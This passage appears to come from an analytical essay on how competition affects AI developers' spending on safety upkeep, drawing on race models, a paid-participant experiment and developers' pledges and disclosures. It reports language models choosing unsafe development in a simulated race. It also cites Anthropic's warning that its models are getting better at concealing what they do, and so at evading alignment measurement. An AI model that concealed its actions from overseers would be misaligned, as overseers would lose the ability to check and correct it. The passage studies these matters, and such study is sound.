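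Some damage from neglect is permanent. A developer cannot investigate an incident from logs it never kept or take back leaked private data, and experienced staff who have left may not return. Being able to catch up later should lower upkeep during a boom and raise it afterwards, provided that the developer survives that long and can repair the damage.

### Investors who can afford a loss

Suppose a careful developer is certain to triple in value, while a careless one has a 40% chance of growing tenfold and a 60% chance of becoming worthless. The careless one has the higher average return, at four times its starting value. An investor with equal stakes in twenty careless developers, whose outcomes are independent, has an 87% chance of at least tripling their money. An employee who depends on just one of them has a 60% chance of losing everything.

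Investors with many holdings have reason to accept more risk than a company's employees, because the failure of one company matters little to them. Similarly, many bodies carry copies of the same gene, so the loss of one body matters little to the gene's survival. In this respect, a company with diversified owners is more like an organism than a family business is.

Diversification lowers upkeep only if the companies fail independently. If one AI developer's accident frightened customers away from the whole industry, an investor who owns shares in several developers would lose on all of them. That investor might therefore press each company to do more upkeep. Which effect is stronger depends on how investors divide their money and how far the damage from an accident spreads.

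### Harm to outsiders

These differences all affect how well a developer looks after its own interests, but upkeep also protects people with no stake in the company. To include them, suppose that neglect does *k* times as much harm to outsiders as to the developer.

In the toy model of an expanding population, a developer that spends a share *s* on upkeep grows at the rate *b*(1 − *s*) − *μ* − *c*/*s*, and its best share is √(*c*/*b*). Counting the harm to outsiders multiplies the cost of neglect, *c*/*s*, by 1 + *k*. The net benefit to society becomes

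*b*(1 − *s*) − *μ* − (1 + *k*)*c*/*s*

which is highest when *s* = √((1 + *k*)*c*/*b*). If outsiders lose eight times as much as the developer, the best share for society is three times the best share for the developer. The table uses the same values as before, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.02.

| Outsiders' loss as a multiple of the developer's (*k*) | Best share for the developer | Best share for society |
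|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 14% |
| 1 | 14% | 20% |
| 3 | 14% | 28% |
| 8 | 14% | 42% |

The developer's best share stays the same because outside harm does not affect its growth. With *k* at 8 and the background hazard close to zero, a developer that spends 14% on upkeep grows at a rate of 0.72 a year, while the net benefit to society is −0.41. Spending 42% would lower the developer's growth rate to 0.53 but raise the net benefit to society to 0.15. If *k* were above 11.5, society would be better off without the product at any level of upkeep.

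The model counts all of the developer's growth as a benefit to society and measures every harm in the same units, so the exact figures mean little. The square-root relationship is more informative. The best share to spend on upkeep rises more slowly than the harm, so total damage must be nine times as large to justify three times the upkeep.

This gap does not depend on competition, since even a monopoly with excellent foresight would spend too little if others bore most of the harm. Competition can widen it, because a developer that voluntarily spends 42% will grow more slowly than one that spends 14%.

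### A disaster that ends the race for everyone

A bad enough accident could put every developer out of business, even careful ones, for example by causing a catastrophe or leading governments to ban the technology. Suppose that each developer's neglect adds *c*/*s* to the risk of such a disaster and does developers no other harm. All developers face the same added risk, so it gives none of them an advantage over another. Of any two developers, the one that spends less on upkeep grows faster for as long as the race lasts, and selection alone would push upkeep towards zero.

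A developer with foresight would do better, because it would count its own loss. Its best share is √(*c*/*b*), or 14% with the usual numbers. But if there are nine equal developers, the other eight together lose eight times as much as it does, which amounts to setting *k* to 8. All nine would be best off if each spent 42%, though each would gain by spending less while the others kept spending 42%. Harm to the public would raise the best share further.

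In nature, selection between groups can oppose selection within them, because groups that destroy themselves leave room for others. The same could happen among AI developers if a disaster shut down one country's industry and more careful developers elsewhere took over its customers. If a disaster ended AI development everywhere, no careful developers would remain to replace the ones that failed.

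## What models and experiments on AI races predict for safety spending

Selection lowers safety by changing which developers, model versions or practices survive and grow. A race can lower it even if every developer stays in business, because each one decides how careful to be based on what it expects its rivals to do. If they all expect the others to cut corners, they may all do so before any of them loses a customer.

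Economists analyse such situations by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium can leave every player worse off than some other set of choices. For example, the nine developers in the last section would all be best off if they all spent 42% on upkeep, but each would gain by spending less.

### Capability minus safety

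Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that was published in a journal in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. (This *μ* is unrelated to background hazard.) The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race. Its system then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

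The larger *μ* is, the more the winner is decided by talent and resources rather than by skipping precautions. Teams also care who wins. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and that all *n* teams choose the same safety level. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, *ε*, raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by *ε*, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance at

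*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With five teams, *μ* at 2 and *e* at 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4 and can expect a payoff of 0.08. If all five had chosen full safety, each could have expected 0.2.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. The table gives results from their formulas with *e* set to 1, which means that a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

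| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, *μ* = 2, two teams | *μ* = 2, five teams | *μ* = 10, two teams | *μ* = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams to a race usually makes a disaster more likely. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

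Knowing more about capabilities also tends to make the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. But when enmity and *μ* are both low, a race in which teams know each other's capabilities can be safer than one in which they know only their own.

The model simply assumes that safety slows a team down. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, gives the usual reason, which is that meeting higher technical standards takes resources.

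### When being first matters

How far this applies to real companies depends on several assumptions, which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield set out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) while working at OpenAI. They argued that competition could lead AI companies to underinvest in safety, but described their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios.

These models assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which may not be true. A company that enters a market later can learn from the leader's research, see what customers want and wait for regulations to settle, and some studies find that these benefits often outweigh those of going first. If arriving second is only a small disadvantage, a developer has little reason to skimp on safety to arrive sooner.

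Race models also tend to have a finish line, whereas AI developers may be in a perpetual race to stay ahead. Askell and colleagues think their argument still holds for a perpetual race if several companies are close together and nobody's lead is secure. A company with a large lead has less reason to trade safety for speed. A perpetual race is also a better model of safety maintenance, since a developer can never stop monitoring.

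As a worst case, they assumed that companies care only about profit. They did not believe this, and warned that treating companies this way can help make it true. They also thought that customers, courts and regulators gave AI companies weaker reasons to be careful than companies in most industries have, partly because customers cannot judge how safe a complex model is.

If these assumptions hold, careful development becomes a problem of cooperation. Askell and colleagues expect companies to cooperate more easily when they trust one another, all gain a lot from being careful, and all lose a lot if nobody is. It also helps if a careful company loses little when a rival cheats, and the rival gains little by cheating.

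### More rivals

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a decision closer to setting the maintenance share, in which each developer divides limited resources between safety and speed. Spending more on speed raises a developer's chance of being the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more developers, more of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives.

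When there are enough developers, all of them race, even though each expects to end up worse off. Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

Suppose, for illustration, that five developers are racing with equal chances of winning. The winner gets 100 if the race is safe, but there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe in which every developer loses 150. Each developer can expect to gain 10 from the chance of winning and lose 75 from the chance of catastrophe, for a net payoff of −65. A developer that drops out gives up its chance of winning but would still suffer in a catastrophe. Even if its exit lowers the chance of catastrophe to 45%, its expected payoff falls to −67.5. It therefore stays in, although all five would be better off if nobody raced.

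The effect of extra funding on safety also depends on the number of developers. More resources per developer always bring AGI closer. They also make it safer when there are few enough developers that racing has a positive expected payoff, because developers spend some of the extra money on safety. When there are more developers than that, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. A funding boom could therefore help or harm safety maintenance.

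But in at least one model, more rivals can reduce the danger. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) analyses players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. In this model, the danger appears once there are two competitors, and each additional one makes the race less reckless. All the players choose the same level of activity even if they value the prize differently, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels can be an equilibrium.

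The effect of adding a fourth or fifth leading AI developer depends on how the danger arises, and theory alone is not enough to determine which model is more accurate.

### When rivals slow down by themselves

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them.

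In their model, each company can at any time set the speed at which its capability advances, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a constant rate, *g*, below 1. Whenever the more advanced company is above the threshold, a disaster can permanently end both companies' profits. A company's profits grow at a rate *α* when its own capability advances at full speed, and shrink at a lower rate, *β*, when its rival's does.

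Companies can race at full speed or stay safe by keeping pace with the threshold. The outcome depends on how the hazard from racing compares with the growth a company would give up by slowing down.

| Hazard from racing | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the growth each gives up if both slow down | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between the two values | Racing or pacing |
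| Above (1 − *g*)*α*, the growth a company gives up if it slows down alone | Pacing, but not racing whatever happens |

In the middle range, both companies would prefer pacing but may get stuck racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two companies level with the threshold would each get 0.400 from pacing and 0.345 from racing forever, measured relative to their current profits. But a company with a slight lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets only 0.340, because it gains a short period of safety but loses its lead. Racing straight away is therefore slightly better.

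In this model, companies restrain themselves only if the technology is dangerous enough to threaten their own profits. Harm to others, however great, is not enough to sustain permanent pacing. Faster safety progress and more patient companies both make pacing easier to sustain. But when the hazard rises steadily with distance above the threshold, racing remains a possible equilibrium even if safety progresses almost as fast as development.

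Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a company's progress becomes visible only when it releases a model, it can race in private and build up a lead before its rival notices. At low hazards, pacing is impossible even without secrecy, while at high hazards it remains possible however long the rival takes to notice. For much of the range in between, the companies can sustain pacing only if that delay is short enough.

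This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowledge of rivals usually increased the danger. The results differ because teams in Armstrong's model choose a safety level only once, so a team that learns a rival is close behind can only respond by taking more risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies choose repeatedly, and the fear of setting off a race discourages each of them from speeding up. Their model probably fits safety maintenance better, because maintenance continues year after year.

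### How strong the pressure might be

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the pressure to race. The model covers a possible future period that starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each decide how much of their computing power to devote to capability research. A catastrophe would destroy all three companies' stakes. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

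Racing companies devote 50% of their computing power to research and complete the period in 18 months. If a common rule set the share that maximised their joint profits, they would devote 0.06% to research, take 69 months and face a 6% chance of catastrophe.

Gan measures competitive pressure by how much risk an extra month of delay must remove before a company will accept the delay. The measure of risk is cumulative hazard, which is about the same as the probability of a catastrophe when risks are small. Under the common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it removes 0.25 percentage points of risk, but a racing company requires 8.3 percentage points.

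| Reason to hurry | Percentage points a month |
|---|---|
| Profits that arrive later are worth less | 0.25 |
| Each company ignores what a catastrophe would cost the other two | 0.50 |
| An earlier arrival improves a company's odds of commercial leadership | 7.5 |

The last figure depends on how much an early arrival improves a company's odds, which Gan inferred rather than measured. Gan started from companies that devote 50% of their computing power to research and calculated how strong the contest must be to explain that share. If real companies hurried partly out of overconfidence, for example, this method would attribute that haste to the contest.

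The share of the added catastrophe risk attributed to the contest also depends on the order of the calculation. If Gan removes the contest while each company still ignores the others' losses, 91% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule disappears. If companies already count the full danger from their own research, removing the contest accounts for only 39% of the difference. The order matters because a company that ignores its rivals' losses gives more weight to every private reason to hurry, including the prize. The two figures average 65%, but the average falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

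One careful company achieves fairly little by itself. If it cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two slow down only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the common rule would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. They expect that if a company credibly commits to a slower and safer approach, its competitors will slow down in response.

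Gan's main results hold safety research at 5% of computing power, so they do not predict how much companies would devote to it. The model could not easily predict this, because serving customers has no value in it, and a company free to choose would move all the computing power it uses for customers into safety research.

In Gan's model, requiring companies to spend more on safety also leads them to race faster. Raising every company's safety share to 25% cuts the chance of catastrophe in a race from 75% to 54%, but the companies raise their research from 50% to 75%. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the chance would be 4%. Faster racing also undid between 26% and 34% of the benefit of making safety research more productive, over the range of improvements Gan tested.

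### An experiment with paid participants

Few researchers have tested whether people in a race behave as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company in a race against one other participant.

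The game was much like the one in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020). In each round, two players acting as companies chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe moved it one and a half. The companies also split 4 units of income in proportion to their speed that round, and a company that chose Safe paid 1 unit for its precautions. After that payment, each company earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 units if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, it earned 2.4 units and its rival earned 0.6.

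The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The company in front won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies shared the prize. Only a winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

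The table gives a player's expected earnings over nine rounds, the average length implied by the rules, if both players make the same choice every time.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Player Unsafe, rival Safe | Player Safe, rival Unsafe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5.4 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5.4 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

When the maximum setback risk is 60% or 90%, a player who always chooses Unsafe against a rival who always chooses Safe does worse than if they had always chosen Safe too. But the player needs only one Unsafe choice to beat that rival. Choosing Unsafe in one of nine rounds brings a setback risk of just 10%, even when the maximum is 90%, and raises expected earnings from 59 to 99. A small shortcut can also win the whole prize in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

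Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a person's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles before the race, to predict how often that person chose Unsafe. Instead, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups, and their choice of gamble did not help predict how they would race.

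After seeing how people behaved, Fernández Domingos and Han added the group with a maximum risk of 10%. These participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time, and the difference from each of the other groups only just reached statistical significance.

The researchers then searched the data for other patterns. In their main analysis, the best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's last move. The odds were about twice as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe. In another analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more aggressive throughout, the link was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). Some of the apparent retaliation may therefore come from pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks from the start.

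The evidence that falling behind leads players to choose Unsafe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, those further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two versions of the full analysis (*p* = 0.048 and *p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, those further behind were estimated to be less likely to choose it again.

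Every participant had a rival and a prize to win, so the experiment cannot show how much competition itself increased Unsafe choices. Measuring that effect would require a comparison group with no rival. The setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas much of the harm from neglected AI safeguards would fall on outsiders.

Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which players copy strategies that earn more than their own. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the simulation in *Humans Are More Diverse*. With fairly strong selection, it predicted 99% Unsafe choices at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. Among real participants, Unsafe choices did not drop this sharply between 60% and 90%. The simulation comes close to their behaviour only when selection is very weak and players often switch strategies at random, so the match is weak evidence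 that imitation produced the behaviour.

### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues, who included both original researchers, had AI language models play the game. They compared seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with the human participants over the first five rounds. The models' share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 33% of the time, and the human participants did so 56% of the time.

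The best predictor of a player's next move was the rival's last move for people and Claude Sonnet 5, the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano, and the maximum risk for two of the Gemini models. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of play into eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while most of the models used only a few.

In races with three to five players, adding competitors had no consistent effect. The effect of being behind could reverse even within a single model, depending on its instructions. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When its instructions described an executive with a strong appetite for risk, it chose Unsafe 50% of the time when it was last and 63% when it was leading.

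A model can make a sensible choice without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested the understanding of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in detail. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. In another test, its choices varied with the arbitrary letter that stood for Safe. Larger models may do better, but these results are a poor basis for predicting how a company would behave, or even how a language model would make such decisions for a company.

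### Speed is not the same as upkeep

Most of this work treats safety as a decision about how fast to develop AI. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses a safety level once, and chance decides the outcome once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety improves at a fixed rate whatever the two companies do, and neither pays for it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model is closer to covering upkeep because its developers divide a budget, but their spending only makes the arrival of AGI safer and doesn't fund years of monitoring afterwards.

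The omission can change a model's conclusions. Gan assumes that safety knowledge builds up steadily and never fades, which makes delay very valuable in the model. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at any given level of capability to 36% of what it would otherwise be, and the 69 months under the common rule would cut it to 0.3%.

Suppose instead that a tenth of this protection wore off each month, as filters might if attackers kept finding ways around them. The danger would then fall to 42% and no further, because at that point research would only replace the protection being lost. Research findings last better than filters, so Gan's assumption is reasonable for research. For safeguards that decay, slowing down without spending more on upkeep would achieve much less. Pausing the development of new models would not stop existing safeguards from decaying, because customers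 and attackers would keep using the models already released.

Upkeep is hard for rivals to see, so a developer may not learn for years that a competitor has stopped investigating incidents. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a long delay before rivals notice a breach can make restraint impossible to sustain even when both companies want it. If the same is true of upkeep, developers might restrain each other's launches while neglecting the systems they have already released.

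## What AI developers have done with safety upkeep

If competition leads AI companies to underinvest in safety maintenance, there should be some evidence of it in what they have spent, promised and done. A developer chronically underinvests if it does less upkeep than its systems need across several releases, not just during one rushed launch. Outsiders have to look for indirect signs of this because there is no agreed standard for how much monitoring is enough.

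| Sign of neglect | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|
| Upkeep takes a falling share of spending | Almost nothing, because developers do not publish the share |
| Staff skip recurring tests or get less time for them | What employees and outside testers tell reporters |
| Experienced safety staff leave and nobody replaces them | Departures, if people announce them, but rarely replacements |
| A developer drops or misses a commitment | A good deal, provided the commitment was public |

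Most of the available evidence is about public commitments, which are only loosely related to daily upkeep. A promise to pause development under certain conditions requires little of a company until those conditions arise. Whether the company keeps or drops that promise doesn't necessarily show whether it still monitors its released models as carefully as before.

### What developers disclose about spending

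No leading AI developer publishes a budget for safety maintenance. Epoch AI, a research group, has broken down the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, using news reports and the Chinese companies' share-offering documents. The breakdown covers computing power for research, computing power for serving customers, staff, and other costs, with no separate category for safety.

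Data on safety headcounts are just as scarce. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, surveyed nine companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026) and asked, among other things, roughly how many technical staff worked mainly on safety. Five companies returned the survey, and only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". OpenAI and Anthropic listed teams without giving their sizes.

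Anthropic has come closest to publishing the share of its resources that goes to safety upkeep. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how they divide their computing power, and gave a snapshot of how Anthropic divides its own. Safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

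The figure covers only one week, so it can't show a trend. It also covers only research computing, which leaves out salaries and probably most monitoring of products in use, and it may include one-off research. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025. If 6% of that had gone to safety, it would have been about $250 million, or 2.5% of the company's $9.7 billion in expenses.

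The 6% is not comparable with OpenAI's 20% for its new monitoring, which is a percentage only of the computing power being monitored.

Some outsiders have tried to estimate the share of AI companies' research that is about safety from what the companies publish. *How much of AI labs research is safety* collects the titles and dates of each company's research, uses a language model to judge whether each title is about safety, and fits a curve to the proportion over time. This measures what companies choose to publish, and a team that spends its time investigating incidents may publish nothing. Comparisons between companies are also shaky, because Google DeepMind lists its papers in an index while OpenAI and Anthropic post to their websites.

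### A promised fifth

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than they are. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years.

The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. That same month, about half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that it had never received the promised share of computing power and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for processors.

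OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023 to safety work, but did not keep the pledge. This is probably the clearest case of a safety budget losing out inside a leading developer, although the work was mostly research and not upkeep. Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, safety's share would have shrunk as the company's computing power grew, because the pledged amount was fixed. If the total grew tenfold, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be only 2% of the new total. A pledge meant to protect upkeep as a company grows has to be based on current resources.

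### Why comparing companies misleads

The developers with the most advanced models also tend to publish the most safety work, although few figures are available for comparing companies. If safety competed with growth, one might expect the fastest-growing developers to do the least safety work.

Biologists faced the same puzzle. Animals that have more young should have less energy left for survival, but in many wild populations the animals with the most young also live longest. In 1986, Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong explained why this need not contradict the trade-off. Animals differ in how much food they acquire as well as in how they allocate it, and a well-fed animal can put more energy into both reproduction and survival. Similarly, in the biologists' example, a family that spends more on its house has less left for cars, but families with expensive houses usually have expensive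 cars too, because they are rich.

Suppose that one AI lab has 100 units to spend and puts 4% into upkeep, while another has 10 units and puts in 8%.

| | Large lab | Small lab |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 100 | 10 |
| Share spent on upkeep | 4% | 8% |
| Spent on upkeep | 4 | 0.8 |
| Spent on growth | 96 | 9.2 |

The large lab spends five times as much as the small lab on safety upkeep and ten times as much on growth, so its ratio of upkeep to growth spending is half the small lab's. Each lab can spend more on safety only by spending less on growth, and vice versa, but the amounts alone don't show this tradeoff because the large lab spends more on both.

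The condition for this reversal is simple if budgets and shares vary independently. Let *m* be the average share spent on upkeep, *v* the standard deviation of that share, and *C* the standard deviation of budgets divided by the average budget. Across companies, spending on upkeep and spending on growth rise together when

*m*(1 − *m*)*C*² > *v*²(1 + *C*²)

If the average share is 6% and the standard deviation is two percentage points, a *C* of only about 0.085 is enough to hide the trade-off, meaning that budgets typically differ from the average by about 9%. Real budgets differ far more. Epoch AI's figures imply that Z.ai spent about $370 million on research computing in 2025, if the first half of the year was typical. To match 6% of Anthropic's spending on research computing, Z.ai would have had to spend two-thirds of its own research computing budget on safety.

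The same problem affects claims that a company is doing more for safety than it used to. Suppose a developer doubles its budget every year, starting from 100 units, while cutting the share for upkeep from 8% to 6% and then to 4.5%. It will spend 8 units on upkeep, then 12, then 18, and can truthfully announce that its safety spending has more than doubled in two years. Whether it is neglecting upkeep depends on how fast the upkeep work has grown. Anthropic has given investors some reason to think this work is growing quickly. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors its models are doing a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research. The company added that it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned, because they are getting better at concealing what they are doing.

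Biologists avoid this problem by giving animals the same food, or by changing one animal's workload and seeing what it gives up. The nearest equivalent for companies would be to track the share that one developer devotes to safety over several years, but outsiders can't yet do this.

### The AI Safety Index

The most systematic comparison of developers is the Future of Life Institute's index, whose fourth edition came out in July 2026. The institute's staff gathered public documents, test results, news reports and survey answers up to 3 June and sorted them under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded each company in the areas they knew best, using absolute standards and no fixed weights. The institute averaged the grades, counting an A as 4.0 and a C as 2.0.

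| Company | Score | Grade, summer 2026 | Grade, winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded |

Four companies' grades fell and one rose. This is weak evidence of decline, because the institute had added two indicators and a reviewer since the winter. The fall in OpenAI's grade is also doubtful, because the institute lists the grade as a C in its tables and a C+ in its text.

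The ranking partly follows company size, as van Noordwijk and de Jong would have predicted, but Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, got a D+.

A more serious problem for assessing upkeep is that the index mostly grades documents and policies. A few indicators concern recurring work, such as monitoring the models that staff use internally and handling incidents. Z.ai, for example, has no published safety framework, which lowered its grade, but it told the institute that within the past year it had tested a full rollback of a model and held at least one live emergency drill. Nobody has checked those answers. The institute acknowledges that it has to take companies' word for such things and often cannot distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure.

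The reviewers found some gaps in testing. No company had run trials to measure how much its flagship model would help a person cause serious harm, and hardly any had submitted their safety tests to independent review. OpenAI said that outside testers had finished only after its model was in broad use inside the company. Google DeepMind admitted that it had adjusted Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests and had not mentioned this in the summary it published with the model. It called the changes very minor, and they may have been, but retesting after a change is a form of upkeep that is easy to skip when the change seems small.

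The reviewers' finding that attracted the most attention was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to stop development if their models came too close to specified dangers. OpenAI's revised framework, for example, lets the company adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long pressed for drastic action on AI and that several of the reviewers share its worries. Mistral objected that the index penalises developers that let customers download their models and add their own safeguards. Neither point casts much doubt on the finding about pledges, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new documents.

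### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's retreat is the best documented of the four. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards each level would require. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause if a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready.

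OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) within months, and eleven companies besides Anthropic now have one, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI. This safety practice spread by imitation, probably because rivals could read Anthropic's policy.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, it could not clearly determine from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Second, it had hoped that governments would step in as models became more capable, but they had moved slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness. Third, it would eventually need some safeguards that no company could manage alone. Its example was the highest of five levels of protection against model theft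 defined by the think tank RAND. RAND says this level is not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

Williams and Freund found that the change had not lowered any of Anthropic's existing safeguards. Anthropic promised to keep its protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its competitors did, and it took on new recurring work. It will publish a Risk Report every three to six months on its released models and on internal models that pose significantly greater risks. An outside reviewer will check once a year whether it has followed its main procedures. If a competitor adopts a more effective safeguard, Anthropic will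 make a significant effort to match it, as long as the cost is comparable.

Anthropic has weakened its commitments about future safety work. It had committed to meeting the fourth RAND security level, which is meant to stop thieves working for a government, but now only recommends that level to the industry. It also published a list of safety goals but called them non-binding. It did not promise a minimum number of staff or a minimum investment for those goals, which Williams and Freund thought it could have done. Such a promise would have been the most direct protection for upkeep that any developer has offered.

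Anthropic's old policy started with strong safeguards, but a footnote let the company lower them if competitors were not meeting similar standards. The new policy starts with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Both rules depend on what rivals do, but they could have very different results. If every developer followed the old rule, they would all keep strong safeguards until one of them lowered its own, whereas under the new rule they could all wait indefinitely for one another to act.

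Because of the footnote, people disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter insisted that the change was massive because the old policy had been presented as unconditional. Williams and Freund were less troubled because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause. They reacted negatively at first, but came to think it was better to admit the limits than to leave in place a promise the company wouldn't honour. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments, and that he appreciated its honesty about it.

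By 8 July, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Frequent revision could mean that the company is maintaining its rules or that it is loosening them, and the number of revisions doesn't show which.

### Less time and less disclosure

Most of the evidence about testing comes from people who did it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models for dangerous abilities, compared with several months previously. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months, and one of them said that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

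Both accounts could be true. Companies also release models more often than in 2023, so testing time per release can fall faster than testing time per year. For example, a company that went from six months of testing on one annual release to one week on each of eight releases would cut its yearly testing from 26 weeks to eight. That is still a steep cut, though each release may differ less from the last. Automated tests can make up some of the loss, but probably not for dangers that testers find only after weeks of unscripted testing.

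In *AI safety shake-up*, Barrett (2026) reported that researchers responsible for safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit within a week of each other in February. But both companies were hiring quickly, and without headcounts outsiders can't tell whether their safety teams shrank.

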